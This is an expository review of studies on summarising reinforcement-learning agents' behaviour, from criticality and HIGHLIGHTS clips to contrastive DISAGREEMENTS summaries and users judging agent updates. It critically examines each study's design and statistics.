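Critical states and HIGHLIGHTS clips both depend on the agent's own estimates, so both can miss the situations in which it fails. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) measured how well an agent's estimates identify these situations in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. They compared the estimates with what they call *true criticality*, how much total reward the agent would lose on average if it took random actions for the next n time-steps.

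They calculated it by replaying a game from the same moment many times with random actions. For a single random action, it equals the gap in Huang and colleagues' value-based definition if the Q-values are accurate and the agent takes the best action. At the crossroads above, a random move would reduce the expected reward from 400 to about 311, a loss of 89.

The agents' estimates were often too high or too low. One Pong agent averaged between 20 and 21 out of 21, almost the maximum winning margin, yet it apparently underestimated how critical some situations were. Huang and colleagues left open whether to trust a policy that performs well but treats the wrong states as critical. They suspected not, because such a policy might fail in unfamiliar situations. The Pong agent shows that this combination can occur, but not how such an agent would perform outside its usual game.

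Grushin and colleagues also examined agents' estimates of how critical the situation was just before they died in Beamrider, a shooting game. For one agent, 47% of deaths came when its estimate was among its highest 5%. For another, trained with a different algorithm, the figure was 22%. Both figures would be about 5% if the estimates were unrelated to the deaths, so the estimates give some warning. But a supervisor who watched only the top 5% of moments would have missed more than half of the first agent's deaths and more than three quarters of the second's. Even for the deaths she caught, one time-step of warning would often be too short for her to react.

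### Eleven ways to compose a summary

Showing other kinds of moments might reveal more failures. Sequeira and Gervasio, in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (a 2019 preprint, published in 2020), tested several kinds, which they call *interestingness elements*:

- *Frequent* and *rare* moments are the states that the agent visited most and least often.
- *Certain* and *uncertain* moments depend on how evenly the agent spread its actions in a state. The measure is the entropy divided by its highest possible value, so it runs from 0 (always the same action) to 1 (all actions equally often). For the two policies with four actions described above, it would be 1 and 0.12. The most certain moments resemble critical states under the entropy-based definition.
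- The *best* moments are states that the agent valued at least as highly as every state that it had seen follow them. A state worth 500 counts if the states that followed it were worth 500, 480 and 300. The *worst* moments are states that it valued no more highly than any that followed.
- A *sequence* runs from one of the worst moments to one of the best. A search program looks for likely paths between them and picks the end point with the highest combination of likelihood and value.

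"Best" and "worst" refer to the agent's own estimates, which can differ from what its designer wants. One agent in the study had an aversion to water. It never entered the river it had to cross, and it gave its highest value to a position beside that river.

Sequeira and Gervasio made eleven kinds of summary from these moments. Six each had four clips of a single kind. Three combined opposites, with two clips of each: best and worst, certain and uncertain, or frequent and rare. Another had one clip of each of the six kinds, and the last showed a single sequence of up to 80 time-steps. Sequeira and Gervasio also preferred clips from different stages of the game, which they told apart by the score.

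The counts and probabilities came from 2,000 games during training and 2,000 afterwards, but all the clips came from the later games, so viewers did not see mistakes the agent made while trying things out. A moment could still count as uncertain because the agent had varied its actions there during training, even if it no longer did.

### Three Frogger players with different weaknesses

In this version of Frogger, a player has three lives and moves up a level by getting two frogs across the road and the river. It loses a life if a car hits the frog, if the frog falls into the river or drifts off the screen on a log, or if the player uses up its 100 moves for the level. Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents with different strengths and weaknesses. In 2,000 games after training, they did as follows:

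| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The high-vision agent could see cars from far away, which made it so cautious on the road that it often ran out of moves. The fear-water agent received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the size of the reward for getting a frog across. It never learned to jump onto the logs, so it stayed near the road until a car hit it or its moves ran out.

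Eighty-two people took part, and the researchers excluded five who had done badly on a quiz about the game or finished too quickly. Each participant saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, so each kind had about 42 viewers. Participants saw the three agents side by side, without scores, levels or remaining lives, and thought they were watching human players.

For each player, participants selected the parts of the screen where it usually spent the most time and the parts where it needed more practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help, and said how confident they were in their answers.

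### Which summaries showed strengths and weaknesses

Sequeira and Gervasio measured accuracy by comparing the pattern of people's answers with the agents' actual performance. The result ranges from 0 (the same pattern) to 1 (completely different). It is useful for comparing summaries, but it isn't the share of people who were wrong. The last two columns below compare the three agents with each other.

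| Clips in the summary | Where the optimized agent needs practice | Where the high-vision agent needs practice | Which agents reach higher levels | Which agents need more help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Worst | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
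| Best and worst | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each kind | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Summaries that mixed frequent and rare moments did best overall and were the only ones with a low number in all four columns. Summaries of frequent moments alone helped people judge which agents reached higher levels but misled them about which needed help. Summaries of rare moments alone had the opposite effect.

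Summaries of successes were most misleading about the high-vision agent. A separate measure, also from 0 to 1, compared people's ratings of whether this agent could reach advanced levels with the levels it reached. The mismatch was 0.95 for summaries of the best moments and 0.91 for the certain ones, but 0.48 for the worst moments and 0.52 for the uncertain ones. The measure doesn't show the direction of the error, but people who had seen only good moments presumably overrated the agent. It could do every part of the task but was too slow, and a few clips of successful moves would not show how slow it was.

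People who saw only the worst moments underrated the optimized agent and tended to think that all three agents failed about equally. Rare moments did not reliably show failures. The high-vision agent's rarest moments were on logs near the left edge of the river, so viewers saw little of the road, where the agent spent most of its time and had most of its trouble.

More variety did not always help. The summary with one clip of each kind was longer than the others, yet people were often wrong after watching it and were less confident than with any other summary. Sequeira and Gervasio think the mixture confused viewers. People were most confident after watching a single sequence, although it gave them a poor idea of what the high-vision agent could do.

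These comparisons are less certain than they may look in the table. Sequeira and Gervasio showed that the choice of clips significantly affected people's answers, but they did not test which summaries made the answers significantly more accurate. Each summary had about 42 viewers, so small differences could be due to chance. No group saw random or HIGHLIGHTS clips, so we can't tell from this study whether showing frequent and rare moments together would work better than either of those methods.

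The results for the fear-water agent have a more basic problem, because any disagreement among participants would have produced them, even if the average rating had been exactly right. All eleven summaries got a mismatch of 0.98 or 0.99 for the agent's level and its need for help. The agent reached level 1 and lost all three lives in every game, so its performance did not vary. The mismatch measure compares the spread of two sets of numbers as well as their averages, and it is always close to 1 when only one set varies.

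The question about practice has a similar flaw. Sequeira and Gervasio based the correct answer on where the agent died, and the fear-water agent never died in the river. Someone who realised that it needed to practise jumping onto logs would have been marked wrong, although the researchers name this as its main difficulty.

Two later papers, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *IxDRL* (2023), extend the approach to agents based on neural networks. *IxDRL* uses seven measures, including riskiness and familiarity. Both papers report computational studies, so they don't show whether people learn more from the new measures.

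### Situations that no recording contains

Even a good mixture of clips can only show situations the agent has already met. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could predict what an agent would do in other situations. The agent had learned to reach a goal in a small grid of four connected rooms, always starting from the same room. It usually succeeded from that room but failed when it started from another.

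One group watched ten random recordings, and another watched ten that contained the agent's most critical states under the entropy-based definition. All of these recordings began in the familiar room. A third group watched recordings in which a program first walked the agent to a random spot in the four rooms and then let it continue by itself.

Participants then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and had to pick which of three videos showed what it did next. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. People who had watched random recordings were right 4% of the time, and those who had seen critical states were right 15% of the time. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always reached the goal, and many people probably chose it after watching ten recordings of success. The third group was right 36% of the time, so the extra variety prevented the error but hardly helped people predict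 what the agent would do. Each group had only ten people, but the first two scored so far below chance that bad luck is unlikely to explain it.

In a second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from each of the four rooms. They were right 63% of the time after seeing random recordings, 64% after critical states and 69% after the more varied recordings. These differences were not significant. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one room, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, more than the average in any group. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere.

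Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures on overall performance to a summary, along with short explanations of what the clips show. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied similar information for robot arms that carry out household tasks on request. They recruited 112 people online and gave them different combinations of success rates and descriptions of typical failures from real evaluations. Participants judged the robot, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing.

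Success rates and descriptions of failures each made people feel better able to assess the robot. Success rates had the larger effect, but people also valued the descriptions because they gave a better idea of the risks. Someone can use a success rate of 80% to estimate how often the robot will fail, and a description such as "grasps the can but then halts" to know what to look out for. The online participants only watched videos and could not intervene, so it remains unclear whether such a description would help anyone take over at the right moment.

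## Showing two agents in the same situation

In the Pacman agent selection tasks, participants compared two players by watching a separate summary of each. *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir's paper on comparing agents, gives two reasons why separate summaries can fail. If both agents are good, HIGHLIGHTS may pick the same moments for both, such as reaching the goal or escaping a danger, and both may act correctly there. For example, two self-driving cars may both brake for pedestrians and take the correct exit, so their summaries look alike even if one car follows others much too closely for the rest of the journey. If the summaries show different moments instead, a viewer can't tell what either agent would have done in the other's position.

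A *contrastive summary* shows two agents, or two versions of one agent, acting from the same situation. Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm makes these summaries.

### How DISAGREEMENTS finds its clips

The algorithm needs a simulator that can return to a saved state, and it needs both agents' Q-values. With the settings from the user studies, it works like this:

1. One agent, the *Leader*, plays the game. At each state, the algorithm looks up which action the other agent, the *Disagreer*, would take there. Both agents always take the action with their highest Q-value.
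2. If the two actions differ, the algorithm saves the state and lets the Disagreer play on from it. The Disagreer gets five steps in Frogger and ten in Highway, the driving simulator that Septon and colleagues also used.
3. The algorithm then returns the game to the saved state, and the Leader carries on until the next disagreement.
4. After ten games, the agents swap roles and the process starts again.
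5. For each Leader, the algorithm ranks all the splits by how much the two end states differ in value, and makes a video of the top five.

The agents swap roles because the Leader determines which parts of the game viewers see. If a frog that never enters the river were always the Leader, every clip would show a disagreement on the road.

Each clip shows the Leader's moves before the split, then both agents' moves after it on the same screen. A red rectangle marks one agent and a black rectangle marks the other, and the rectangles move apart after the split. To avoid repetition, the algorithm leaves out clips that begin or end in the same state as another clip, or that share too many states with one. It also leaves out clips in which the agents are back in the same state just before the end.

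### Ranking the splits

The Q-values of two agents may be on different scales, so the algorithm first converts each agent's values to a scale from 0 to 1:

Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − lowest Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q),

where the lowest and highest are taken over all the states and actions for that agent. The value of a state is the sum of the two agents' highest converted Q-values there:

V(s) = maxₐ Q′_Leader(s, a) + maxₐ Q′_Disagreer(s, a).

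The importance of a split is the difference between the values of the two end states:

importance = |V(Leader's end state) − V(Disagreer's end state)|.

In an invented example from Frogger, the Leader's Q-values run from −1,000 to 4,000 and the Disagreer's from 0 to 1,000. At the edge of the river, the Leader jumps onto a log and the Disagreer moves sideways along the bank. Five steps later, the Leader's frog is one jump from a lily pad and the Disagreer's is still on the bank.

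| End state | Leader's highest Q-value | Converted | Disagreer's highest Q-value | Converted | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump from the lily pad | 3,500 | 0.9 | 800 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| On the bank | 1,000 | 0.4 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The importance is 1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8, out of a possible 2. Suppose that in another split the frogs pass a car on different sides and end up one square apart, with V = 1.20 and 1.15. The importance of that split is only 0.05, so the river clip ranks far higher.

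Amitai and Amir compare end states because a disagreement may not affect where the agents end up. Each agent may rate the other's move far below its own, yet both may reach the same place a few steps later, as when two drivers overtake a car on different sides.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, describe COViz, a method that shows what an agent did alongside what would have happened if it had begun with its second-best action. When they picked moments in Highway by the gap between Q-values, the car returned to its original path so quickly that the two versions looked almost the same. They picked moments by the difference between end states instead.

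Adding the two agents' estimates also partly implements Amir and Amir's suggestion that no agent should decide alone which of its moments people see. If a weak agent hasn't learned that a place is dangerous, the other agent's low estimate can still put the moment in the summary. This doesn't help if neither agent has learned about the danger.

A weakness of the conversion to a common scale is that it depends on each agent's most extreme Q-values. If the Disagreer in the example had one badly wrong estimate of −9,000, its converted values for the two end states would be 0.98 and 0.95 instead of 0.8 and 0.5, and the Disagreer would have almost no influence on the ranking. An agent could easily have such an estimate for an action it has rarely tried.

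### Finding the better Frogger player

For the first study, Amitai and Amir trained three agents to play Frogger. The expert averaged 110,000 points. An agent with limited vision, which detected cars later, averaged 55,000, and an agent with half the expert's training averaged 50,000. These averages were the ground truth for how well each agent played.

Seventy-four people recruited through Mechanical Turk watched either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS summaries. For each of the three pairs, they chose the player they thought performed better, explained the choice and rated their confidence. They could replay the videos as often as they liked. The researchers did not tell them when a player appeared in more than one pair. Participants received $3, plus 10 cents for each correct choice.

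People who watched DISAGREEMENTS chose correctly more often on every pair. The percentages appear only in a chart, but the first version of *I Don't Think So* gives an effect size, the rank-biserial correlation, which for answers that are either right or wrong equals the difference between the two success rates:

| Pair | Gain with DISAGREEMENTS | p |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited vision | 49 points | about 0.00002 |
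| Expert and half-trained | 49 points | about 0.00002 |
| Limited vision and half-trained | 24 points | 0.018 |

The paper prints the first two p-values as 1.6⁻⁵ and 1.7⁻⁵, which literally equal about 0.1 and 0.07. These must be misprints for 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which fit gains of this size.

A gain of 49 points means that at most 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group recognised the expert in either pair, since no group can score above 100%. They did no better than guessing, although the expert scored about twice as much as the other players. HIGHLIGHTS does not always fail in Frogger, since Amitai and Amir had checked in a separate experiment that it helps people compare players whose skills differ substantially.

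One clip may account for much of the failure. Participants in the HIGHLIGHTS group often described the expert as indecisive, which Amitai and Amir trace to a clip of the expert's frog leaping back and forth between logs. Everyone in the group apparently saw that clip, and it could have affected both comparisons with the expert. The gain was only half as large for the pair without the expert. The average advantage of DISAGREEMENTS might have been smaller if the study had used several different HIGHLIGHTS summaries of each player.

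People who chose the half-trained player in the third pair may have been right, since each player's ten games were too few to show which was better.

Accuracy was much higher with DISAGREEMENTS, but the ratings barely differed. Satisfaction was slightly higher, though not significantly so (p = 0.17). Among people who chose correctly, there was no significant difference in confidence.

### Comparing drivers when neither is better

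Amitai and Amir used Highway for a second study because the road has no end and the driver has no destination, so good drivers can behave in different ways. All three drivers received a reward for avoiding collisions, along with rewards of their own:

- ClearLane got a reward for high speed and for distance from the car in front.
- SocialDistance got a reward for distance from the nearest cars.
- FastRight got a reward for high speed and for driving in the right-most lane.

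Forty-five people compared FastRight with each of the other two drivers, using both kinds of summary in random order. For each pair, they answered two questions about which driver showed a given trait more strongly, rather than choosing the better driver. The drivers' reward functions determined the correct answers. Amitai and Amir left out the ClearLane and SocialDistance pair because both drivers tend to keep their distance.

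The results were mixed. People did better with DISAGREEMENTS when comparing FastRight with SocialDistance (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of SocialDistance happened to show it only in the rightmost lane. On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, they did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly (p = 0.187). In some of those clips, ClearLane had no cars in its lane and drove faster than FastRight, so it seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance.

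Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, because a study of 45 people could easily miss a moderate disadvantage. They add that HIGHLIGHTS is known to be better than random clips, but the study they cite used Pacman. Septon and colleagues found no significant advantage for HIGHLIGHTS over random clips in Highway.

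Most participants said the two methods were equally helpful. Among the rest, more people found DISAGREEMENTS helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasant to watch.

The formula for importance may explain why DISAGREEMENTS did less well here than in Frogger. A split ranks highest when both agents assign a high value to one end state and a low value to the other. This works for comparing skill but not preferences. Suppose one driver speeds into an open lane while the other settles in the right-most lane, and each driver's converted value is 0.9 for its own end state and 0.3 for the other's. Both end states then have V = 1.2, so the importance is zero. The algorithm would rank this split last, even though it shows how the drivers differ.

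In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) make the related criticism that existing methods for comparing agents treat every difference as one of ability. They propose three conditions for a difference in preference: each agent strongly favours its own action, they value the starting state about equally, and they value their respective end states about equally. The split between the two drivers can meet all three, so a summary of preferences could use splits that DISAGREEMENTS discards.

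### Better clips or a better display?

The group that watched DISAGREEMENTS saw different moments of the game from the HIGHLIGHTS group, but the videos also differed in other ways:

- Both agents were on the screen at once, starting from the same state, whereas each HIGHLIGHTS video showed one agent.
- Each agent appeared in ten clips instead of five, because there were two videos of five clips and both showed both agents.
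- In the first version of *I Don't Think So*, which reports the Frogger study, Amitai and Amir say that they slowed the DISAGREEMENTS videos down to make two agents easier to follow.

Amitai and Amir acknowledge the difference in display, but neither of their studies can separate its effect from that of the choice of clips. The Frogger result shows that their display and choice of clips together work better than separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. People might have done just as well with HIGHLIGHTS moments if they had seen both players act from each one.

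Two more groups would separate the effect of which moments are shown from the effect of showing both agents together. One would watch the moments that HIGHLIGHTS picks, with both agents on screen starting from the same state. The other would watch the moments that DISAGREEMENTS picks, but in separate videos of one agent each. All four groups would need to see the same number of clips, played at the same speed.

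| | One agent per video | Both agents on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | in the Frogger study | missing |
| DISAGREEMENTS moments | missing | in the Frogger study |

In the COViz study, Amitai and colleagues showed everyone the same four situations for each driver and asked which rewards mattered more to the driver. People who saw ordinary clips answered 31% of the questions correctly, while people who also saw the path after the second-best action answered 42% correctly. This is weak evidence that the display matters, because each group had about 30 people and they reported no test of this difference. The second path also added information about the driver, so the groups differed in more than the display.

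### Robots in a crowd

*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) provides better evidence about the choice of clips, because all its participants saw two robots at once. The robots walk through crowds and choose from a continuous range of movements instead of a short list, so the researchers could not use DISAGREEMENTS directly. Two robots moving at 1.00 and 1.01 metres per second technically disagree, so almost every state would count as a disagreement. Researchers could ignore differences below some threshold, but they would have to tune it for each task.

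Du and colleagues also wanted a more systematic way to find revealing situations than waiting for them to come up in a few games. Their program controls the simulated surroundings of the robots and tries many sequences of events, spending more time on the promising ones. Both robots face the same events. At each step, the program scores a sequence by the squared difference between the robots' actions:

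dₐ = Σᵢ (action of robot 1ᵢ − action of robot 2ᵢ)²,

where i runs over the numbers that describe an action, such as speed in each direction. This measure alone could reward two robots that keep swerving in opposite directions and finish in the same place. The program therefore adds a second term at the end, calculated in the same way from the robots' final states. It does not use Q-values, so a robot's wrong estimates cannot hide its mistakes. But it also can't tell an important difference from a harmless one, such as two equally good routes around a group of people.

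The three robots were snapshots of one robot at different stages of training, with average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5. Each had to cross a space with ten simulated people without touching anyone. Du and colleagues used their search to make six paired clips, one for each of the three pairs of robots in each of two layouts. For comparison, they made six more with random events. These also showed two robots in the same situation, so the two sets of clips differed only in how the situations were chosen.

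Forty people took part through Mechanical Turk. In the first part, they watched six paired clips, chose the better robot in each and rated how difficult the choice was on a nine-point scale. In the second part, they watched a clip of each pair and ranked all three robots. The robots had neutral numbers as names because a name that hinted at a robot's training would have given away the answer.

| Task | Random situations | Searched situations | Guessing |
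|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two robots | 54% (65 of 120) | 95% (114 of 120) | 50% |
| Ranking all three correctly | 30% (12 of 40) | 65% (26 of 40) | 17% |

The odds ratio for the first task is about 16. Du and colleagues report no significance test, but the gap is much too large to be chance variation among participants. Putting two robots in the same situation is not enough, because people who saw them in random situations could hardly tell which was better. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) also varied the situation while keeping the display the same, and found that the choice of situation mattered when people compared old and new versions of one agent.

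The ranking task was harder than the first result would suggest. If people had judged each of the three pairs correctly 95% of the time and combined their answers, at least 85% would have ranked all the robots correctly, but only 65% did. They had to remember which number belonged to which robot across three clips. The second part also used a different layout, and its clips may have been less clear.

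People found the searched situations easier to judge. They rated 56% of the choices "very easy" and none "very hard", compared with 28% and 8% for the random situations. But people could find the robots easy to tell apart and still rank them wrongly. After watching random situations, 80% agreed that it was easy to tell the robot they ranked last from the one they ranked second, although only 30% had the whole order right.

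The search may also have let viewers pick the better robot without paying much attention to how the robots move. It adds the second term of its score when at least one robot has reached its goal, so it should favour clips in which one robot arrives while the other is still far away. Viewers can then choose the one that arrives. The score doesn't require this to be the better robot, and one search result for each pair and layout is a small sample. If the worse robot had happened to arrive first in one of the six clips, a sixth of the answers in the first task could have gone the other way.

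## Judging whether an update made the agent better

Developers often change an agent after people have started using it. Users then have to decide whether the new version is better than the old one, and if the agent learns from their corrections, they may have to do this repeatedly. Solomon and colleagues studied this decision in an October 2025 preprint. They warn that learning from feedback can leave an agent unchanged or make it worse, for example because the reward doesn't capture what the user wants or because there is too little feedback.

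They define the value of a policy π as

V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)],

the expected total reward when R reflects the user's own preferences and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An update helps if V is higher for the new policy than for the old one. V covers every situation the agent may meet, but a user sees only a few demonstrations.

### Correcting an agent in a gridworld

The agent in the study moved around a small grid with coloured balls, lava and a goal. It could go forward, turn left, turn right or pick up a ball, and a game ended at the goal or after 70 steps. The researchers taught participants this scoring rule:

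| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Collecting a blue ball | +4 |
| Collecting a green ball | +2 |
| Collecting a red ball | −2 |
| Entering lava | −3 |
| Each step | −0.1 |

An agent that collects two blue balls and a green one in 30 steps scores 8 + 2 − 3 = 7. Crossing one lava tile to fetch a blue ball gains 1 point before counting steps, so it raises the score only if it takes fewer than ten extra steps. Because all participants learned the same scoring rule, the researchers could say which version was better without asking about individual preferences.

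After a tutorial, a quiz and three practice games, participants completed five rounds. In each, they watched the agent play on a board, reviewed its moves and entered the action they preferred wherever they disagreed. A program then proposed a new version of the agent that matched as many of their corrections as possible. Except in the control group, participants saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep.

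Each update replaced the agent's policy with another from a set of six that the researchers had trained in advance, each with different weights for the balls and hazards. The agent did not learn during the study. The program counted only the moves that participants had corrected and ignored the ones they had accepted. Suppose someone corrects an agent three times for picking up red balls. A policy that avoids red balls matches all three corrections, even if it walks through lava that the old one avoided.

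### Four ways to show an update

The researchers recruited 308 people through Prolific, a website for online studies. They removed those who failed an attention check or gave no relevant corrections, which left 280 in four groups:

| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration (control) | 69 | a notice of the update |
| Same board | 62 | both versions on the board with their corrections |
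| Random board | 76 | both versions on one of 18 prepared boards |
| High-contrast board | 73 | both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

The control group had no choice because the new version took over automatically. The researchers told the other three groups that an update could make the agent worse. These groups all saw the same kind of display, which avoids a problem in the DISAGREEMENTS study, where the effect of better clips couldn't be separated from the effect of a better display.

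Solomon and colleagues marked each choice in two ways. A choice was correct in general if the participant kept the version with the higher average score on the 18 boards. It was correct locally if the participant kept the version that scored higher on the board with the corrections.

### Who noticed the harmful updates

The high-contrast group made the most correct choices in general, significantly more than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001). Its advantage came mainly from harmful updates:

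| Update and measure | Same board | High-contrast board | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, correct in general | 42.0% | 72.7% | 0.0002 |
| Helpful, correct locally | 89.8% | 77.7% | 0.004 |

The high-contrast group doesn't seem to have caught more harmful updates simply by rejecting more updates of every kind. That would have meant rejecting more helpful ones too, but the group did slightly better than the same-board group on helpful updates when the measure was the average over 18 boards.

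The paper includes the control group in these tests, although its members made no choices. Their "accuracy" is the share of updates that helped, which was 65% in general and 74% on the board with the corrections. This is a useful benchmark because anyone could reach it by accepting every update. If the other groups faced the same mix of updates, the same-board group had to judge 77% of the helpful ones correctly to reach 65% overall. The high-contrast group needed only 61%, and it clearly beat the benchmark (p < 0.0001). The same-board group did not significantly beat the local benchmark of 74% (p = 0.088), even though its members had watched both versions on the board they were judging.

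The p-values for these choices are too low. Solomon and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic, U, counts how often a result from one group beats a result from the other, with ties counting half. If each person contributed one result, U could not exceed 62 × 73 = 4,526 for the same-board and high-contrast groups. The paper reports 24,771, so they must have treated several choices by the same person as independent.

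For the harmful updates, the percentages and the U of 3,472 exactly match 29 correct choices out of 69 and 56 out of 77. Each total is larger than the number of people in its group. The 146 choices also covered few different updates. If the starting agent was one of the six policies, there were at most 15 harmful updates, because six policies make 15 pairs and a switch within a pair can be harmful in only one direction. One pair with a very revealing board could have affected the result considerably.

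In the abstract of a 2026 seminar, Solomon and colleagues describe a second experiment with an arcade game called FruitBot. The high-contrast group again judged updates better, mostly because it noticed the harmful ones. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke, but the abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the benefit was as large.

Satisfaction ratings did not reflect the difference in accuracy. They averaged 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the high-contrast board and 4.61 for the random board, with no significant differences. However, participants rated the same board higher than the high-contrast board for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55, p = 0.042). This seems fair, since only the same-board group could see whether the agent now handled the same situation differently.

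### Better on one board, worse on the others

In the control group, 74% of updates improved play on the board with the corrections, but only 65% improved average play. So at least 9% of updates improved play on that board without improving it overall. This is to be expected, since the program picks each update to match corrections from particular boards.

An invented example shows what this does to the same-board group:

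| Version | Score on the board with the corrections | Average over 18 boards |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | 8 |
| New | 7 | 7 |

Someone who sees only the first board has good reason to keep the new version. The researchers would mark her choice as correct for that board but wrong in general, even though she understood the demonstration perfectly.

The 42% may therefore reflect the boards as much as people's judgment. Solomon and colleagues think that participants often assumed an update had helped unless they saw clear evidence against it. One could check the boards' influence by calculating how often the version that did better on the displayed board was also better on average. If, for example, that was true of only 45% of the harmful updates in the same-board group, its members read their boards almost perfectly and the boards misled them. The researchers had the scores for this calculation,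 but the paper doesn't report it.

One result favours their explanation. On harmful updates, the same-board group was not reliably better than the high-contrast group at judging locally, even though its members had watched both versions on the relevant board, while the others had usually seen only the old version there. Seeing both versions should have given unbiased viewers an advantage. But the paper doesn't specify whether "harmful" in this comparison means harmful on that board or on average, and the number of choices was small.

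Whether a user should care more about one board or the average depends on what she needs. If the agent will mostly work in one kitchen, she may reasonably accept an update that makes it worse in other kitchens. She may also reject an update that raises the average, because it breaks something she relied on. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) formalises this concern for systems that give recommendations. It calls an update *locally compatible* with a user if

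for every input x: (she trusts the system on x, and the old version is right on x) ⇒ the new version is right on x.

Suppose a hospital system predicts which patients will soon return, and a doctor has learned to trust it for heart patients. An update then corrects 50 errors for other patients but adds 10 for heart patients. The system is now more accurate overall, but the doctor will probably miss the new errors because she no longer checks its predictions for heart patients. The gridworld study could not detect this kind of harm because it judged each version of the agent by total score.

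### Do people assume that updates help?

Solomon and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that people often keep trusting a system after updates have made it worse. But Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people who gave a system feedback trusted it less, even when it had improved.

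Researchers showed 153 people three rounds of photographs in which a system had supposedly marked the human faces. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. Some participants corrected the marks and were told that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds. The others only said whether each image was marked correctly. The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, even when it was improving.

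These groups differed both in the work of making corrections and in the belief that the system was updating. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated these factors in an experiment with 107 people and a system that was always 80% accurate. Telling people that the system was updating did not significantly change how accurate they thought it was (p = 0.676) or how much they trusted it. However, some may not have believed it, since those who were told this rated their agreement that the system used their feedback correctly at an average of only 4.71 out of 7. People who made corrections thought the system had changed more for the worse, but their trust and their estimates of its accuracy were no longer significantly lower.

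In all these groups, people thought the system became less accurate over the three rounds. In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Its accuracy also stayed at 80%, but people thought it was improving, even those who gave no feedback and heard nothing about updates. Apparently, people can think a system is getting better or worse when it hasn't changed.

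Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that it matters whether a correction has one right answer, like the position of a face, or is partly a matter of opinion, like which words best reveal a passage's topic. They did not test this separately from the switch from images to text. The gridworld corrections resemble the face corrections, because the scoring rule makes some moves better than others. If the suspicion is right, the gridworld participants should have been inclined to doubt the agent, yet the same-board group accepted 58% of harmful updates. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the boards misled that group. The comparison is loose, though, because choosing between two versions differs from estimating one system's accuracy.

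### Finding the board with the biggest difference

To find the high-contrast board, a program has to run both versions on the available boards and score them by the correct rule. But a program that can do this can also average the scores and tell the user which version is better, which is the question the method is meant to help people answer.

This is acceptable in an experiment on whether the choice of board matters. It is a serious problem for a real product, where the user gives feedback because the system's model of her preferences is inexact. If that model wrongly included a liking for red balls, the system would search for large differences in the wrong score, and it could miss the board where the new version collects all the red balls and does little else differently.

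Even with the correct rule, the biggest difference can mislead people about which version is better. If a new version gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 8 on the last, its average score rises by (17 − 8) / 18 = 0.5 points. The high-contrast group would see only the board with the loss and would probably reject the update. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

A program without the true scores could look for boards where the two versions behave differently. DISAGREEMENTS does something similar with the agents' own Q-values, and Du and colleagues compared two robots' movements to find revealing situations. Solomon and colleagues did not test such a method. It would sometimes pick a harmless difference, such as two equally short routes to the same ball, so people would probably notice fewer harmful updates than they did with the high-contrast board.

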